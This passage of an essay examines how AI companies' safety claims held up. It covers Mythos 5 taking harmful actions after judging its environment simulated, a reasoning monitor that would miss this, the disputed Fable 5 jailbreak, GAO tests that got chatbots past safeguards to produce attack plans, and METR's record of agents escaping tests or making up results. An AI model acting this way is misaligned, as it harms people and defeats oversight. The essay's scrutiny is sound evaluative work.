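The fourth claim has held up best. Anthropic tested several safeguards against the incidents and reported which ones failed, which makes its conclusion more convincing than a general statement that production safeguards would have worked. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated too. This failure is especially relevant to OpenAI's case, because OpenAI's agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about breaking rules, and a monitor that catches such agents may miss one whose reasoning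 concludes that it is doing nothing wrong.

### What the system card had said

In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low", though it also disclosed some reckless behaviour. It now says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. At least two of the incidents had already happened by June, one in January, which Anthropic found only in August, and one in April. The evidence was in Anthropic's files when it wrote the card, but nobody had looked for it.

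A failure rate would not necessarily have helped. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or 0.004%. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The behaviour was rare mainly because the circumstances that led to it were rare. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Readers of the June card therefore needed to ask which situations that a working agent might meet were outside the scope of the tests.

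The replication also has limits. Before doing anything harmful, the models always said that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing real-world conclusions from the 80% figure.

Later, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its stated alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Yet Mythos 5.1, that model's twin, behaved better on the test that best matches the incidents, taking severely harmful actions in only about 30% of the simulated runs. Greater ability may account for some of the rise in stated risk, since a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Some of it probably reflects what Anthropic had learned about its methods. The higher rating doesn't by itself show that alignment became worse, and the replication suggests that it improved.

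The UK government's AI Security Institute found further cases of OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute is adding network controls and live monitoring. An environment that a company calls isolated may therefore be inadequate, as those of other competent testers have been.

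### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch in June that it had done extensive internal and external red-teaming to make sure nobody could easily jailbreak the model. "Easily" is an important qualifier. The system card's forecast of several days against top experts was more precise, and the card also reported the UK institute's quick jailbreak for single answers.

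Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, which by its definition must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

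The definition is reasonable, since a filter against weapons development has not failed if somebody gets the model to explain basic chemistry. But Anthropic was defining what would count against its own claim, and it stated the definition publicly only after somebody had challenged that claim. Some of the answers may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback for blocked requests. That would be a good defence of Fable 5 but not of the product, because a user who gets a dangerous answer doesn't care which model wrote it. Anthropic's strongest point is therefore the third, about the content of the answers, and outsiders would need to see the complete answers to check it.

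On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all users.

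The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime.

Neither the order nor its lifting was a test result, so they don't prove that the safeguards had failed or that they now work. Judging Anthropic's forecast would require knowing how long the Amazon researchers worked, how skilled they were and how much of the forbidden help they obtained. The forecast holds if they needed a week to get one narrow answer, but it was wrong if they unlocked most hacking tasks in an afternoon. The government also had wider concerns, since it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

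Before the launch, a customer could have asked Anthropic what result it would count as a failure. A published answer would have made both disputes much shorter. It might also have helped the government, which had to decide within days how serious the reported bypass was.

### The government's covert tests

In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy questions for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four did. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and each produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

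The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually and have several layers of protection. The investigators' tests don't contradict this. The chatbots' safeguards responded in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, and they worked as designed for a while before the investigators got past them with common techniques. But the companies' statement gives no attack budget, so readers can't tell from it how long the safeguards would withstand an attack.

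Anthropic told SecurityWeek that separate filters enforce its strongest protections against the most dangerous risks, such as biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks. Companies have good reason to concentrate on the harms that could kill the most people, but someone who reads about thousands of hours of red-teaming on those subjects may assume that the same protections apply to planning a conventional bombing. A reader who asked which subjects the strongest protections cover would have avoided that mistake.

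GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but the chatbots turned it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months. This weakens the defence that the information is already public, which companies often use, including Anthropic in its reply about Pliny. An answer made entirely of public information can still be dangerous if the hard part is putting the pieces together. To measure how much time the chatbots saved, though, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to plan the same attacks without them.

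The results are weak evidence about any single company. GAO tested each chatbot once and did not disclose which one produced which plan, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. Readers therefore can't tell whether Claude was harder to get round than Grok, or whether one company's safeguards held for 11 hours and another's for one. The results are enough to show that the problem was common in the spring of 2026. If every such test had the same chance of success, four successes in four tests would make any chance below about 47% implausible.

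All four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. This is probably true, because all four have released newer models, but it is another claim without a number. GAO could check it by repeating the same scenarios with the same time limit. Because GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, it should also add new scenarios, in case the companies have fixed only the ones they know about.

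### Claims that held up

Outside tests have supported some claims. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and went through 18 scenarios of planned violence, such as school shootings. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. Anthropic had long said that it trains Claude to refuse help with violence, and Claude's behavior in this test supported that claim.

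A few months later, GAO got an attack plan out of Claude. Both results can be right, because refusing a teenager's request is much easier than resisting an investigator who spends hours trying to get around the refusal. The claim that Claude refuses to help plan violence is well supported for requests like the teenager's, but wrong if extended to investigators that persistent.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are filters that check what users send to a model and what it sends back. In early 2025 the company reported that 183 people had attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but it cautioned that the system might not stop every such jailbreak. That February it invited the public to attack a newer version. In about 3,700 hours, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a universal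 jailbreak.

Anyone who had remembered only "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" would have been surprised. But the first result was weaker than it sounded. Suppose attackers find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

exp(−3,000 / 3,700) = 44%

The public challenge was therefore consistent with the earlier test and with Anthropic's caution. It refuted only the impression that the filters were unbreakable. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that was much cheaper to run and had withstood about 1,700 hours of red-teaming with no universal jailbreak. By the same formula, a system only as strong as the one in the public challenge would have a 63% chance of that result. The new filters may be considerably better, and their testers may have been more skilled, but the hours alone don't establish an improvement. Readers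 could have calculated the 63% figure as soon as Anthropic published the hours.

Warnings are safety claims too, and several came true. In December 2025, GAO warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. GAO's own covert tests supported this four months later. In April 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company could not rely on withholding its model Mythos Preview: "More powerful models are going to come from us and from others" (The Next Web, 2026). By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models stronger than Mythos Preview.

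Neither forecast deserves much credit, because almost anyone would have made it. Suppose a well-informed forecaster gives an event a 95% chance and a badly informed one gives it 90%. If the event happens, a reader who didn't know which forecaster was which should now think there is a 51% chance that the one with the higher forecast is well informed. If the forecasts had been 70% and 20%, that chance would be 78%. A warning that came true therefore deserves more credit if people disputed it at the time.

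OpenAI's findings about hacking ability are a better example. Before the Hugging Face incident, tests on simulated networks had suggested that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long, multi-step attacks, but real networks might be harder to attack. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". This is hard to dispute for its strongest models, but the evidence is weaker for Sol. The July announcement named Sol first among the models responsible, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. An internal research model did most of the rest.

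### What such a record can prove

Many claims are never clearly confirmed or refuted. In October 2025 OpenAI said that an update to ChatGPT had reduced poor responses in sensitive conversations, such as those about suicide or psychosis, by 65 to 80%. These are relative reductions, so they mean little without the original failure rate and an account of how OpenAI chose the conversations. To check them, an outsider would have to run both the old and the new model on similar conversations and have clinicians judge the answers. The chatbot tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate began a few weeks later and included ChatGPT, but they were about planning violence and didn't include an earlier version for comparison, so they don't show whether OpenAI's claim was right.

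Claims like that rarely make the news, and neither do refusal rates that turn out to be accurate. People know about Hugging Face, Fable 5 and the GAO tests because something went wrong. Suppose companies make 1,000 safety claims in a year and 50 are false. If half of the false claims get into the news but only 1% of the true ones do, readers will hear about 25 false claims and about ten true ones. Around 70% of the claims they hear about will be false, compared with 5% of all claims. Researchers who look for bad examples produce the same effect, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged about the Meta hacking tests that he and others criticised.

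METR has documented 44 cases in which large companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list is useful for finding causes, which is what METR wants it for, and it shows that such failures have happened more than once. But it can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs the 44 cases came from or how many similar cases went unnoticed.

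However common or rare the failures are, a single case can still refute a claim that something is impossible. After July 2026, no company can credibly say that a model will stay inside a sandbox just because it has no direct route to the internet. A single case can also show that a kind of evidence is unreliable, as Anthropic's did for what a model writes about its own beliefs.

Such cases are harder to use for ranking companies, because a correction is partly a sign of error and partly a sign that somebody was checking. Anthropic revised its account of Claude's behaviour because it ran more experiments. A company that accepted its own first explanation would have had nothing to revise. It helps to know who found the mistake, how long it took, and whether the original wording is still available. Anthropic found this one itself within a few months, quoted its earlier position and left the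 July post online. OpenAI added dated updates above its July 21 announcement and kept the original text below them. In one update, it clarified that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

Measuring how reliable a company's claims are requires choosing the claims before knowing how they turned out. Khuu and colleagues' list of 74 claims from the GPT-5 system card would be a good place to start. Two people could separately mark each claim as supported by later evidence, contradicted by it, or impossible to judge. With 74 claims from one card, the estimate would be rough, but it would count the dull claims that turned out to be true. It would also show how many claims were too vague for later events to disprove.
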